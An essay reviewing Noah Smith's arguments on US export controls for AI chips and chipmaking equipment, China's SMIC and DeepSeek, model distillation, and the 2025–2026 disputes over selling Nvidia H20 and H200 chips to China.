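# Noah Smith on AI, US-China rivalry and chip export controls

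## The case for denying China advanced chipmaking, 2022 to 2024

Noah Smith is an American economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion and co-hosts the podcast Econ 102. Since 2022 he has argued that the United States should keep China from making the most advanced computer chips, because he believes a lead in chips makes a war over Taiwan less likely. AI is not his field, and he told the podcast host Nathan Labenz in January 2025, "I'm not an expert. I'm just spitballing here," when discussing what large language models might do in a war. He makes his fullest case for the policy in the same conversation, Cognitive Revolution's *US-China Relations*.

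### Chips and the machines that make them

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. Developers need such chips for training (building a model from data) and for inference (running the finished model to produce answers). The US company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with machines from a few American, Japanese and European suppliers. The hardest machine to replace is the one that prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest patterns. China has no EUV machines from ASML but owns many older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The industry labels each generation of chips in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips.

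Export controls are government rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods, software or services to a foreign country. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes these rules, introduced two kinds, which it described in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The AI-chip controls required a licence to sell China high-performance processors, or anything destined for a Chinese supercomputer. The equipment controls required a licence to supply any factory in China that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips past set thresholds. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories faced a "presumption of denial". Americans also needed a licence to help such factories make chips. Smith later overstated this last rule as a ban on US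 citizens working in the Chinese chip industry.

BIS gave military and human-rights reasons, saying China used these chips for advanced weapons (including weapons of mass destruction), faster military decisions, autonomous military systems and surveillance. AI was part of the purpose from the start. In *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (2022), Matt Sheehan judged that the rules would largely deprive China of the compute, or processing power, it needed to train AI at scale. A year later BIS tightened both sets of rules (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). It added a limit on performance density to catch chips that might be designed to stay under the old threshold, extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and put more types of chipmaking machine on the list. This time officials named military uses of AI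 that worried them, including electronic warfare, signals intelligence and jamming.

Smith cared almost exclusively about the equipment controls. In October 2022, in Noahpinion's *Biden declares economic war on the Chinese semiconductor industry*, he called the limits on chip sales "relatively minor" and compared them to withholding a fish rather than fishing lessons. By lessons he meant machines and people. Most chipmaking know-how is in engineers' heads, and he recalled how South Korean firms had hired retired Japanese engineers and overtaken their old employers. He had expected Washington to hold the controls back as a threat in case of an attack on Taiwan. He thought it acted early because China would soon have made enough of its own chips to ignore the threat. By January 2025 he was calling the ban on chip sales "useless", and he told Labenz that the controls existed to stop China from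 mass-producing leading-edge chips. That describes the equipment controls well but leaves out the AI aims that BIS had put in writing.

### Why better weapons might prevent a war

Smith's argument begins with the claim that China was the first to break off its old relationship with the United States. He told Labenz that the United States spent decades helping China grow rich, which he does not regret because he thinks it better that a billion people are no longer poor. Then Xi Jinping came to power and set out to end China's dependence on American inputs through the industrial plan Made in China 2025, before Washington imposed its tariffs or chip controls. Smith bases his view of Xi's intentions on Rush Doshi's book *The Long Game*, a study of Communist Party documents. He thinks Xi wants control of the sea lanes and internet cables that carry world trade, and an America too weak to object.

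The sequence of events supports Smith on who moved first, but it doesn't settle whether American controls then made China try harder. His answer, in the September 2023 Noahpinion post *Who's afraid of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro?*, was that Beijing would hardly lobby against controls that helped its own industry. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a government can resent controls that hurt it now even if they strengthen its industry in ten years.

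The US and China can destroy each other with nuclear weapons, so neither has to fear conquest. But a threat to end the world is believable only from a country that is about to be destroyed anyway. "You won't destroy the world over that little chunk of land," as Smith put it. An ally facing a limited attack therefore needs conventional deterrence, meaning the attacker has to expect to fail without anyone using a nuclear weapon.

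He thinks the United States is in poor shape on that measure because China can make more of everything. In a December 2024 post that Asia Times republished, he described a war in which both sides use up most of their munitions within weeks, after which the outcome depends on who can build more. He cited a projection by the UN's industrial development agency that China will account for 45% of world manufacturing in 2030, up from 6% in 2000. Liza Tobin also told a US commission that China's industrial base positions it to outmatch American wartime production in a long conflict (*Liza Tobin Testimony*, 2025).

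Quality can make up part of the difference: "they have more stuff, we have better stuff." Smith's main example is precision. The distance at which a blast delivers a given peak pressure grows with the cube root of the explosive's weight, so the weight needed to damage a target grows with the cube of the distance by which the weapon misses. A 100 kg charge that lands 10 metres away produces the same peak pressure at the target as an 800 kg charge that lands 20 metres away. Halving the miss is therefore worth about eight times the explosive. Radiant heat falls off with the square of distance, so for heat the same improvement is worth four times the explosive. For a weapon ten times as precise, the two rules give factors of 1,000 and 100, the range Smith quoted in July 2022 in Noahpinion's *Industrial policy starts with semiconductors*.

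This arithmetic shows why accuracy matters more than bulk. But accuracy gives the United States no edge over an opponent whose missiles are just as accurate. In the same post, Smith conceded that the American weapons then doing so well in Ukraine ran on decades-old chips that China could already make. His case for the newest chips rests on future weapons. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that recognises targets with its own cameras doesn't need that link, but it needs a good onboard processor. Once swarms of such drones fight each other, the side with better chips should win. Smith told Labenz that these swarms existed only in research labs, and that probably nobody knew how much the controls would matter to them. In 2023 he had called the military argument "probabilistic, not a law of the Universe", and acknowledged that old chips might turn out to be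 fine.

In a footnote to the December 2024 post, Smith wrote that China is "technologically on par with other major nations in almost every area". This adds to the difficulty because, if he is right, nearly all of the advantage in quality that is supposed to offset China's quantity has to come from chips.

Smith wants the lead to last about ten years. By then Xi will be around 80 and at the end of a fourth term, and Smith expects Chinese ambitions to cool, as Soviet ones did after Stalin died. The two countries can then repair relations, as they did after Mao. "We'll be friends with China again someday," he said, and he argued that dropping deterrence now would only delay that.

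The Stalin comparison is shakier than the rest. Smith himself noted that nuclear danger peaked in the Cuban missile crisis, nine years after Stalin's death, and that some officials in Beijing are more hawkish than Xi. It is also uncertain whether the lead can last ten years. In July 2022, Smith expected China to eventually get around the controls or steal the technology. A commenter who said they worked at ASML replied that copying an EUV machine would take China at least a decade even with stolen plans, which would be just about long enough if correct.

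Labenz suspected that the policy might bring war closer, because China loses less by attacking Taiwan if it cannot buy the chips made there. He added that some American AI executives were talking of using a lead in AI to dictate terms to Beijing, which would give China a reason to act early. Smith replied that he did not understand the technology well enough to judge, but that Labenz might be right. He said he would have preferred to keep selling China every possible chip and restrict only machinery, tools and software. Although Smith did not say so, this would have eased Labenz's first concern, because a China that still bought Taiwan's chips would have had more to lose by attacking.

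### Factories at home and among allies

Export controls slow China down but don't build chip factories in America, so Smith also looks to industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen domestic industries. When the Senate passed the CHIPS Act in July 2022, with $52 billion mostly for chip factories, he calculated that the money would pay for only two to four of them, but he called it an encouraging start. He also wanted easier permits and help for startups. Most of all, he wanted TSMC and South Korea's Samsung to build in the United States in case China blockaded Taiwan. Shortly before the 2024 election, in Noahpinion's *Biden did stuff, and it looks like it's working so far*, he counted $834 billion of private chip investment that followed the subsidies, but warned that the factories had yet to produce anything.

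TSMC's first Arizona factory ran late after trouble finding skilled workers and a dispute with construction unions, according to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024). It has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, with a yield (the share of chips that work) comparable to that of TSMC's Taiwanese plants, according to City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. By July 2026 it was contributing to profits, as Chen reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). It supplies Apple with 100 million chips a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). The second factory should start volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027. TSMC broke ground on a fifth on 4 December 2026, according to GeekRadar's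 *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). TSMC says it plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, up from $12 billion in 2020.

America is getting the factories Smith hoped for, on a larger scale than he predicted in 2022. It is less clear how much credit the CHIPS Act deserves. National Review's *Is TSMC's Arizona Success a Win for the CHIPS Act?* objects that TSMC announced the first plant in May 2020, more than two years before the Act became law. An analysis from CEPA, a Washington think tank, credits demand from AI companies, arguing that governments can subsidise the building but "you cannot legislate demand". The factories are also incomplete insurance, because chips need packaging, the step that encloses and connects them, and East Asia had 81% of the world's contract packaging and testing capacity in 2021, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*. TSMC plans two packaging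 plants in Arizona, but until America has enough capacity, some American-made chips may still have to cross the Pacific to be packaged.

Smith thinks even complete success in Arizona would not match Chinese output. By his 2024 figures, the Chinese government was spending more than three times the CHIPS Act's total on chips, not counting spending by Chinese companies. A war would also require more than chips. Drones need batteries and motors, for example, and China dominates battery production. The bigger problem is scale, which subsidies for building factories do not solve because they do not supply customers. Unit costs fall as factories sell more, and China's home market gives its firms sales volumes that American firms cannot reach by selling only to Americans.

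His remedy is to pool markets with allies. In Noahpinion's *Friend-shoring vs. Buy American*, he argued that China is too big for the United States to balance alone, and that "Buy American" rules drive away the partners it needs. He wanted Japanese and South Korean battery and car makers to get the same tax credits as American ones. By December 2024 he was calling for the United States to combine tariffs on China, industrial policy and a large common market outside China, and complaining that neither party supported all three. Donald Trump, about to return as president, was threatening tariffs on Canada and Mexico, which would make parts more expensive for American factories and shrink the proposed common market.

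### SMIC's 7-nanometre chip

Critics of the controls often cited a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Smith has dated it to 2022 in one post and to late 2023 in another, but there were two chips. In July 2022 the research firm TechInsights reported that SMIC had made 7-nanometre chips, which it found in a Bitcoin-mining machine. In September, Sam Bresnick and Nathaniel Sher discussed the finding in ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022), where they argued that wider limits on older equipment would hurt American firms and might not do much to slow Chinese ones. The more famous chip was the Kirin 9000S, a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC made for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, released on 29 August 2023.

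The first chip therefore came before the October 2022 rules, so it does not show that they failed. At that time the main barrier was the refusal to sell China EUV machines. SMIC got around it by using DUV machines to expose the same piece of silicon several times, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Smith acknowledged in 2023, after a reader pointed it out, that the phone's processor was probably also in development before the rules.

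Smith thinks the achievement was mostly publicity. He told Labenz it was a "stunt", and in Noahpinion's *America's chip export controls are working* (January 2026) he called it a "Potemkin breakthrough" that helped opponents of the controls. He cited reports of low yields, including one that 80% of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips, which SMIC made by the same process, were defective. Independent analysts agreed at least that the method was costly. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* questioned whether SMIC could make such chips profitably in large numbers, though it based this on the equipment rather than on measured yields.

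"Stunt" still goes too far. ChinaTalk's *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023) called the chip "a real achievement", and the 2022 discovery came from an outside firm taking a product apart. The timing of the phone's release, during a visit to Beijing by the US commerce secretary, does look staged, and the ChinaTalk article treated it as a deliberate snub. Smith was more careful in 2023, when he wrote that China would not let a little inefficiency stop it from making 7-nanometre chips, and that the controls could only slow it down. He compared China with the Soviet Union, which copied advanced American chips but could not make them reliably in bulk.

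Writers disagree about how far that comparison holds. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of Cold War export controls, questions whether the controls on China can be as potent as their advocates claim. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (2023), Patel, Ahmad and Xie wrote that it was "abundantly clear that the export controls are failing". They also listed more tools and materials that Washington could restrict. Smith took up that part of their argument and treated the new chip as a guide to which loopholes to close.

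### A test for Trump

After Trump won the 2024 election, Smith argued that keeping or dropping the export controls would show whether Trump meant to stand up to China. In the December 2024 Noahpinion post *How we'll know if Trump is going to sell America out*, he told readers to ignore the tariffs, which he thought could serve as cover for a retreat. Trump had already cut his threatened tariff on China from 60% to 10%, turned against a forced sale of TikTok and denounced the CHIPS Act. In his first term he had lifted penalties on the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, reportedly as a favour to Xi. Trump could cancel the export controls without Congress, and few voters would notice, so Smith called them "pretty much a pure test of Trump's China policy".

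Smith argued that the controls were worth keeping, citing SMIC's poor yields, the delay of its 5-nanometre process to at least 2026, and the closure of 22,000 Chinese semiconductor companies in five years. The number of closures is weak evidence because he did not say how many companies had opened or how many would have failed without the controls.

The test also did not distinguish between controls on chips and controls on chipmaking equipment. In December 2024, Smith praised a rule from earlier that month for denying China many of the best AI chips, and wrote that AI was fast becoming an essential weapon of war. In January 2025, he told Labenz that the ban on chip sales would fail and that he would never have imposed it. A president who kept the equipment controls but let Nvidia sell to China, as Trump later decided to do with the H200 chip, would fail the test while doing roughly what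 Smith recommended weeks after setting it.

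## What DeepSeek changed in Smith's view, early 2025

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight large language model that reasons through a problem at length before answering. Anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models, and DeepSeek had reported spending only $5.6 million on the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on. Within a week, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Many Americans had assumed that building a leading model required huge numbers of the chips that the US was keeping from China.

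The $5.6 million covered only 2.8 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour, leaving out salaries and all the earlier experiments. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued that even this figure was roughly what one should expect. He wrote that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had been falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also somewhat worse than the year-old American models, so matching it should have taken perhaps half the spending. Together, these two factors meant that V3 would be exactly on trend if it cost an eighth as much as those models. Anthropic's own comparable model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Amodei competes with DeepSeek, but CSIS also judged that the gains followed existing trends and that the surprise was that they came from China.

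Smith said on Cognitive Revolution that he did not see DeepSeek "as a threat to America at all". He then argued in a Noahpinion post that cheaper models might even raise demand for Nvidia's chips, because people would use AI for more things. The largest data-centre companies soon announced nearly 50% more spending for 2025. Smith still called R1 a real achievement and thought it mattered a good deal who had made it.

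### Why he thought model-makers had no moat

DeepSeek is an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. Smith reasoned that if a hedge fund could build a top model, many other companies could too. He could not find a moat for language models, meaning a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from copying a company. Instagram has a moat because everyone is already on it, and ASML has one because its machines are so hard to make.

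Talent didn't look like a barrier to China, because hedge funds are full of people who are good enough at mathematics to learn the field from published papers. China was also training more of the world's top AI researchers and keeping more of them at home. Algorithms didn't look like a barrier either. A model's quality depends largely on small tweaks that only its engineers know, so nobody can copy it exactly, but the field is young and a capable new team can find different tweaks that work about as well. Smith thought this was much easier than reinventing an EUV machine.

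But High-Flyer was an unusual hedge fund. By mid-2022 it had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the best in the world, and CSIS counted only four other Chinese companies with as many, all of them big technology firms. The policy researchers Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang suspected that DeepSeek had needed all this hardware to discover, by trial and error, how to use less of it. If so, R1 is evidence for a narrower lesson than Smith's, that talented newcomers can catch up when they already own a lot of chips.

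Most training data comes from the public internet, and competitors can extract some of the rest through distillation. A developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers and trains a "student" model on them. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The student learns only selected skills and never receives the teacher's parameters, and training it still takes compute.

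OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' answers to build competing ones, but Smith thought terms of service were a weak barrier, especially overseas. He cited a report that Microsoft's researchers had seen people possibly linked to DeepSeek pulling large amounts of data from OpenAI's systems. CSIS considered the evidence of distillation strong because early DeepSeek models often answered "I'm ChatGPT" when users asked what they were. A model could also learn that answer from ChatGPT text posted online.

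Smith concluded that making language models would become a "brutally competitive" business, more like solar energy than software. Companies would need a lot of capital to sell nearly identical products at low margins. To earn more, they would have to build apps on top of the models or help other businesses use them.

### The reply to Aschenbrenner

The same reasoning led Smith to reject Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for extreme security at American AI labs. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the widely read 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to decide the military balance, and thought a lead of one to three years might matter as much as America's technological advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He wanted the labs secured because he thought China could compete by building more data centres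 and power plants than the United States and by stealing American algorithms, or even finished models.

Smith replied that Chinese companies could get much of what they wanted through distillation, without stealing anything, and that they now had researchers who could invent good algorithms themselves. DeepSeek had published its methods, and he also expected secrecy to slow American companies down, because he thought an open research community learns faster than a closed one.

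Aschenbrenner wanted to protect ideas because he thought 7-nanometre chips were good enough for AI and that China might well make them in bulk. Smith thought the ideas would get out whatever anyone did, and that hardware was therefore the only American advantage left to protect.

Smith's reply doesn't fully answer the argument. Distillation works only on a model that outsiders can query, so it can't copy the unreleased systems that worried Aschenbrenner most. DeepSeek's publishing also helps American labs, which can apply its methods to many more chips and keep their own discoveries private. Smith noticed that Americans were already learning from DeepSeek, but he didn't consider that this might leave the side that kept its work private ahead. He allowed that a lockdown might bring a "lucky break" if American companies reached superintelligence first. But he doubted that a war would follow,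 since the United States had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union did and never used it against the Soviets.

### Had the export controls failed?

Opponents of the export controls thought DeepSeek proved that the controls had backfired. Angela Zhang, a law professor, argued in the Financial Times that the chip shortage had pushed Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods. John Villasenor made the same case in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). He wrote that engineers with almost unlimited chips feel little pressure to use them efficiently, while Chinese engineers had no choice. He expected that China would eventually make its own leading chips and have the efficient methods too.

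The timing weakens this argument. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had adapted to get around the October 2022 rules. Those rules barred chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips, so Nvidia could keep selling by reducing only the exchange speed. Washington closed this loophole a year later. Heim and Huang, whom Smith quoted at length on the time lag, said the H800 performed about as well for DeepSeek's work as the H100 that American companies used. They expected the controls to hurt only once Chinese companies had to replace or expand data centres that they had filled before the ban.

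If they are right, the controls had barely affected DeepSeek, so the company is poor evidence that the controls failed or that scarcity made it inventive. CSIS accepted Zhang's point that the H800's slower connections had steered DeepSeek towards certain savings. But every leading lab was already trying to cut costs, and without the controls China might have been further ahead.

Heim and Huang also argued that export controls should be judged by their effect on deployment rather than training. AI companies typically use 60 to 80% of their compute for deployment, which includes answering users and generating data for the next model. A lab may get enough chips for one training run but still be unable to serve hundreds of millions of people. DeepSeek had outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a lack of compute was far more likely.

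On smuggling, Smith relied on Amodei. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 recent Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion. Some were still legal to sell to China, some had probably arrived before a ban, and some looked smuggled. Amodei thought traders could hide $1 billion of business but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. He wanted to deny China the millions of chips that he believed the most powerful AI would require in 2026 or 2027. Smuggling was already close to $1 billion. In mid-2024, reporters for The Information interviewed members of eight networks, each with evidence of more than $100 million in completed deals, for a total of at least $800 million.

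Smith left out the caveats in Heim and Huang's article. The article warned of large-scale smuggling and other loopholes, and noted that Nvidia could still legally sell China the H20, a chip well suited to running models. These are weaknesses in the controls that were supposed to restrict deployment.

### The fourfold compute gap

Smith also reproduced a calculation by Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder. Liang said that Chinese developers needed twice the computing power of leading foreign labs to get the same results. He said they also learned about half as much from their data, so they needed twice as much of it, which doubled the computation again. Together, these meant they needed four times the computing power.

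This is a measure of efficiency, and any shortage of chips would add to the disadvantage. A lab that needs four times the compute and has half as many chips would take eight times as long. CSIS attributed the gap to the H800, which is hard to reconcile with Heim and Huang's view that the chip performed about as well as an H100. Whatever the cause, Liang described Chinese developers as less efficient than their foreign rivals, which fits poorly with Zhang's account.

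Liang also said, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." But Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained by resources than American companies. Smith quoted both men in support of the controls and didn't mention that they disagreed.

### Selling chips or hoarding them

Smith recorded the interview with Labenz on the day he planned to write the post. In the interview he wanted to keep selling China every chip and restrict only the means of making them. In the Noahpinion post he wrote that any American edge in language models would have to come from "export controls and the hoarding of AI hardware". The two positions are hard to reconcile, because the US can't hoard hardware while selling China every chip.

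In the post, Smith wrote that it made sense to try to keep the edge in language models, in case they proved useful in war. This makes it harder to read the second statement as purely conditional, although he had also told Labenz that American supremacy in these models sounded unrealistic. The experts he quoted were defending limits on chip sales, while his own example, the poor yields of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips, concerned the controls on equipment. He may have been changing his mind, since he had told Labenz that he needed to read more about AI supremacy before forming an opinion, but he did not acknowledge a change in the post.

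He also told Labenz that preventing something like DeepSeek "was never the stated purpose" of the controls. This is narrowly true, since no rule named commercial chatbots, but officials had cited military AI from the beginning and cared about Chinese AI more broadly. Former officials told CSIS that by December 2022 they knew that sales of the H800 and a similar chip would keep the policy from having its intended effect on China's AI industry. The government then banned both chips, but too late to stop DeepSeek from using the H800 for V3.

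### How the forecasts look in late 2026

Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier, as Smith expected. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between each open-weight model's release and the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. By this measure, R1 was 130 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date.

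Other estimates show a larger gap. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, with the smallest gap around the release of R1. The private results are probably more reliable, because developers can tune a model to a public test. None of these estimates includes American labs' unreleased models. Even so, the Chinese labs are still within months of the leaders, although Amodei predicted in January 2025 that fewer companies would soon be able to make good reasoning models.

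How they have done it is disputed. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of making distillation the core of their AI development. The agencies alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that DeepSeek had used it to train V3 and R1. But most of the American models they listed for DeepSeek came out after R1, so those models cannot explain the original release, though DeepSeek may have used them for later versions. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

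If the agencies are right, Smith was correct that data gives little protection, but he was too quick to conclude that Chinese labs could keep up on their own. A company that depends on distillation needs someone else to build the better model first. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers gave the same warning about their own method.

Smith's commodity forecast has fared worse on revenue than on profit. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's reportedly rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Some reports had put OpenAI's higher still, but *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion in October. Sellers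 of an ordinary commodity rarely grow this fast, although an industry can grow rapidly on thin margins, as solar panel makers have.

OpenAI, at least, lost $21 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 while adjusted losses widened. These losses don't prove Smith right either. A solar manufacturer struggles when competition pushes the price of a panel down to what it costs to make, but an AI company can charge well above the cost of running its model and still lose money because it is spending so much on the next one.

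Prices and competition are better evidence. In September 2026 the best open-weight model scored three points below the closed leader at 60% of the price, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, describes a crowded market for open models but only about four substantial companies selling closed ones. He and many other customers still pay for the best model because it can do valuable work that the others can't. Once an open model can do a task, though, the cost falls sharply. Smith's solar comparison therefore fits older capabilities better than the newest ones. CSIS compared AI to the drug industry, where research is expensive and copies are cheap. But a drug company gets a 20-year patent to recover its costs, while the leading AI labs have had a few months.

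## The dispute over selling Nvidia chips to China, 2025 to 2026

### The H20 and H200 decisions

At the start of 2025 Nvidia could still sell China the H20, a chip it had weakened to stay within the export limits. The H20 had earned Nvidia $12 to $15 billion in 2024, and large Chinese companies rushed to buy more to run DeepSeek's models. In April 2025 the Commerce Department ruled that the H20 no longer complied, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the department changed course and promised export licences, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026).

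In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Trump defended H20 sales to China in August, calling the chip "obsolete", but Beijing blocked them by telling Chinese companies not to buy it, and Nvidia stopped making it. Smith got this wrong in his main argument against selling AI chips to China, a Noahpinion post of 2 January 2026. He described a rumour that Trump would allow H20 sales, and wrote that the administration "backed off amid a torrent of criticism". The error matters because Smith went on to assume that China would buy whatever chips Washington let it have.

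In November 2025 Trump refused to let China have a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. On 8 December he allowed sales of the H200, the best chip of the previous generation, on condition that the US government received 25% of the revenue. BIS made this official on 13 January 2026, when it stopped presuming that it would deny licences for such chips and began reviewing applications case by case, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). An outside laboratory had to test the chips, and Nvidia could sell China at most half as many as it sold to American customers, as Wang and Delach report in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*.

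Accounts differ on what Beijing did next. Wang and Delach write that it authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 H200s but that the companies had not yet placed orders. Brookings reports that Beijing allowed no purchases, and that by mid-May Nvidia had sold no H200s to the ten Chinese companies Washington had approved. CSIS's *Export Controls* says that Nvidia holds licences for limited quantities but reportedly expects no meaningful shipments soon, because both governments restrict them.

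Smith treated the H200 decision as the result of the test he had set in December 2024, and concluded that Trump did not care about staying ahead of China in AI. That conclusion is too strong, because Trump had refused to sell Blackwells a few weeks earlier. The administration's stated plan was to sell China older chips, keep the best ones and take a share of the money.

### How much of the American lead was at stake

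Smith took his figures from the Institute for Progress report *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, and Huawei did not plan to match it before the end of 2027. The institute estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China from chips produced in 2026. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

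Much of the spread comes from how chips store numbers. Blackwells can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is up to three times as fast as using 8 bits but less accurate. The H200 cannot calculate with fewer than 8. The institute treated about 70% of American production as able to benefit from 4-bit calculation. If developers learn to exploit it fully, that 70% counts three times over, and the American total grows by a factor of 0.3 + (0.7 × 3) = 2.4. This is roughly the step from 21 to 49. With unrestricted sales, the American advantage would be 1.3 to 4.0 times using 8-bit numbers and 2.1 to 6.7 times using 4-bit numbers, depending on how much China bought. (The institute's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2.)

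The institute assumed that China would spend as much on H200s as it would have spent on Blackwells, and get about 70% as much computing power for the money. It allowed for up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies. It also assumed that making H200s could use up factory capacity that would otherwise produce Blackwells for America. China's own output stays tiny in these scenarios only because the equipment controls hold, so the value of withholding chips depends on those controls, which Smith had always considered the most important part of the policy.

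The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of sales. The 21-to-49 figure leaves out smuggling, while the estimates with H200 sales include some smuggled Blackwells. Both cover only chips produced in 2026, not those already installed. The number of chips sold matters even more. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the real issue was whether China got a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million, and cited the institute's view that China would probably buy more than 2 million in a year if nothing stopped it. The January rule capped sales, and Beijing then held back purchases, so the scenario behind the lowest figures did not happen.

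### Would sales keep China dependent?

Supporters of the sales, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, argued that Chinese companies would build on Nvidia's hardware and its CUDA software and then find it hard to switch. Smith replied that China's leaders knew about this plan because Americans kept announcing it. Self-sufficiency in chips had been Beijing's policy for over a decade, so he argued that Chinese companies would buy all the Chinese chips they could get and "simply buy American chips on top of that", which would add to China's compute without slowing Huawei down.

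Smith was right that Beijing would not accept dependence on Nvidia's chips, but wrong about how it would avoid it. Wang and Delach found authoritative Chinese commentators who feared what Huang and Sacks hoped for, that H200s would take customers from domestic chipmakers and that programmers would get locked into CUDA. If those fears are sound, large sales could have slowed China's chip industry after all. But the dependence strategy would still work only if the Chinese government let companies become dependent.

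Brookings compares this with China's treatment of Visa and Mastercard. In the early 2000s China kept both out of domestic payments, although the local company, UnionPay, had a worse network. Mastercard did not process a domestic transaction until 2024, after UnionPay had caught up. Beijing had also learned from the H20 that Washington could withdraw a chip after Chinese companies had built on it.

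Smith thought withholding chips might also limit the scale of China's chip industry. If Chinese AI companies bought only Chinese hardware, that hardware might become so specialised for the home market that it sold poorly abroad, a problem he called "Galapagos syndrome". A commenter on his post objected that Huawei was training tens of thousands of engineers in Malaysia and Egypt, and might be building a second international market outside Nvidia's reach. Smith's case for isolation is also hard to reconcile with his claim that Beijing's complaints prove the controls hurt China. By that logic, Beijing's refusal of the H200 would suggest that buying American chips hurts China too.

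Smith expected people to apply the dependence argument to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines next. Reports in December 2025 described a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory, built by former ASML engineers with some parts from old ASML machines. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Smith suspected that the prototype, like SMIC's 7-nanometre chip, was a publicity exercise, and he doubted that China could replace the ultra-smooth mirrors made by the German company Zeiss.

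The doubts are reasonable, but Smith wants the American lead to last a decade, and 2030 is only halfway through it. A first working chip would still be some way from mass production. He also predicted that ASML would use such stories to seek permission to sell EUV machines to China, and that the administration would probably give in. By April 2026 he was writing that there was very little debate about the equipment controls.

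### From chips to a world war

In the January post, Smith extended his deterrence argument to AI. As long as America is clearly ahead, he wrote, Beijing has to consider that AI might somehow defeat an attack on Taiwan or Japan. Selling H200s would remove that doubt by letting Chinese models catch up. He concluded that the sales made a world war "a bit more likely in the next decade". He had earlier hoped that a delay would outlast Xi, and he now added that China's ageing population might lose its appetite for war or India might become a stronger counterweight.

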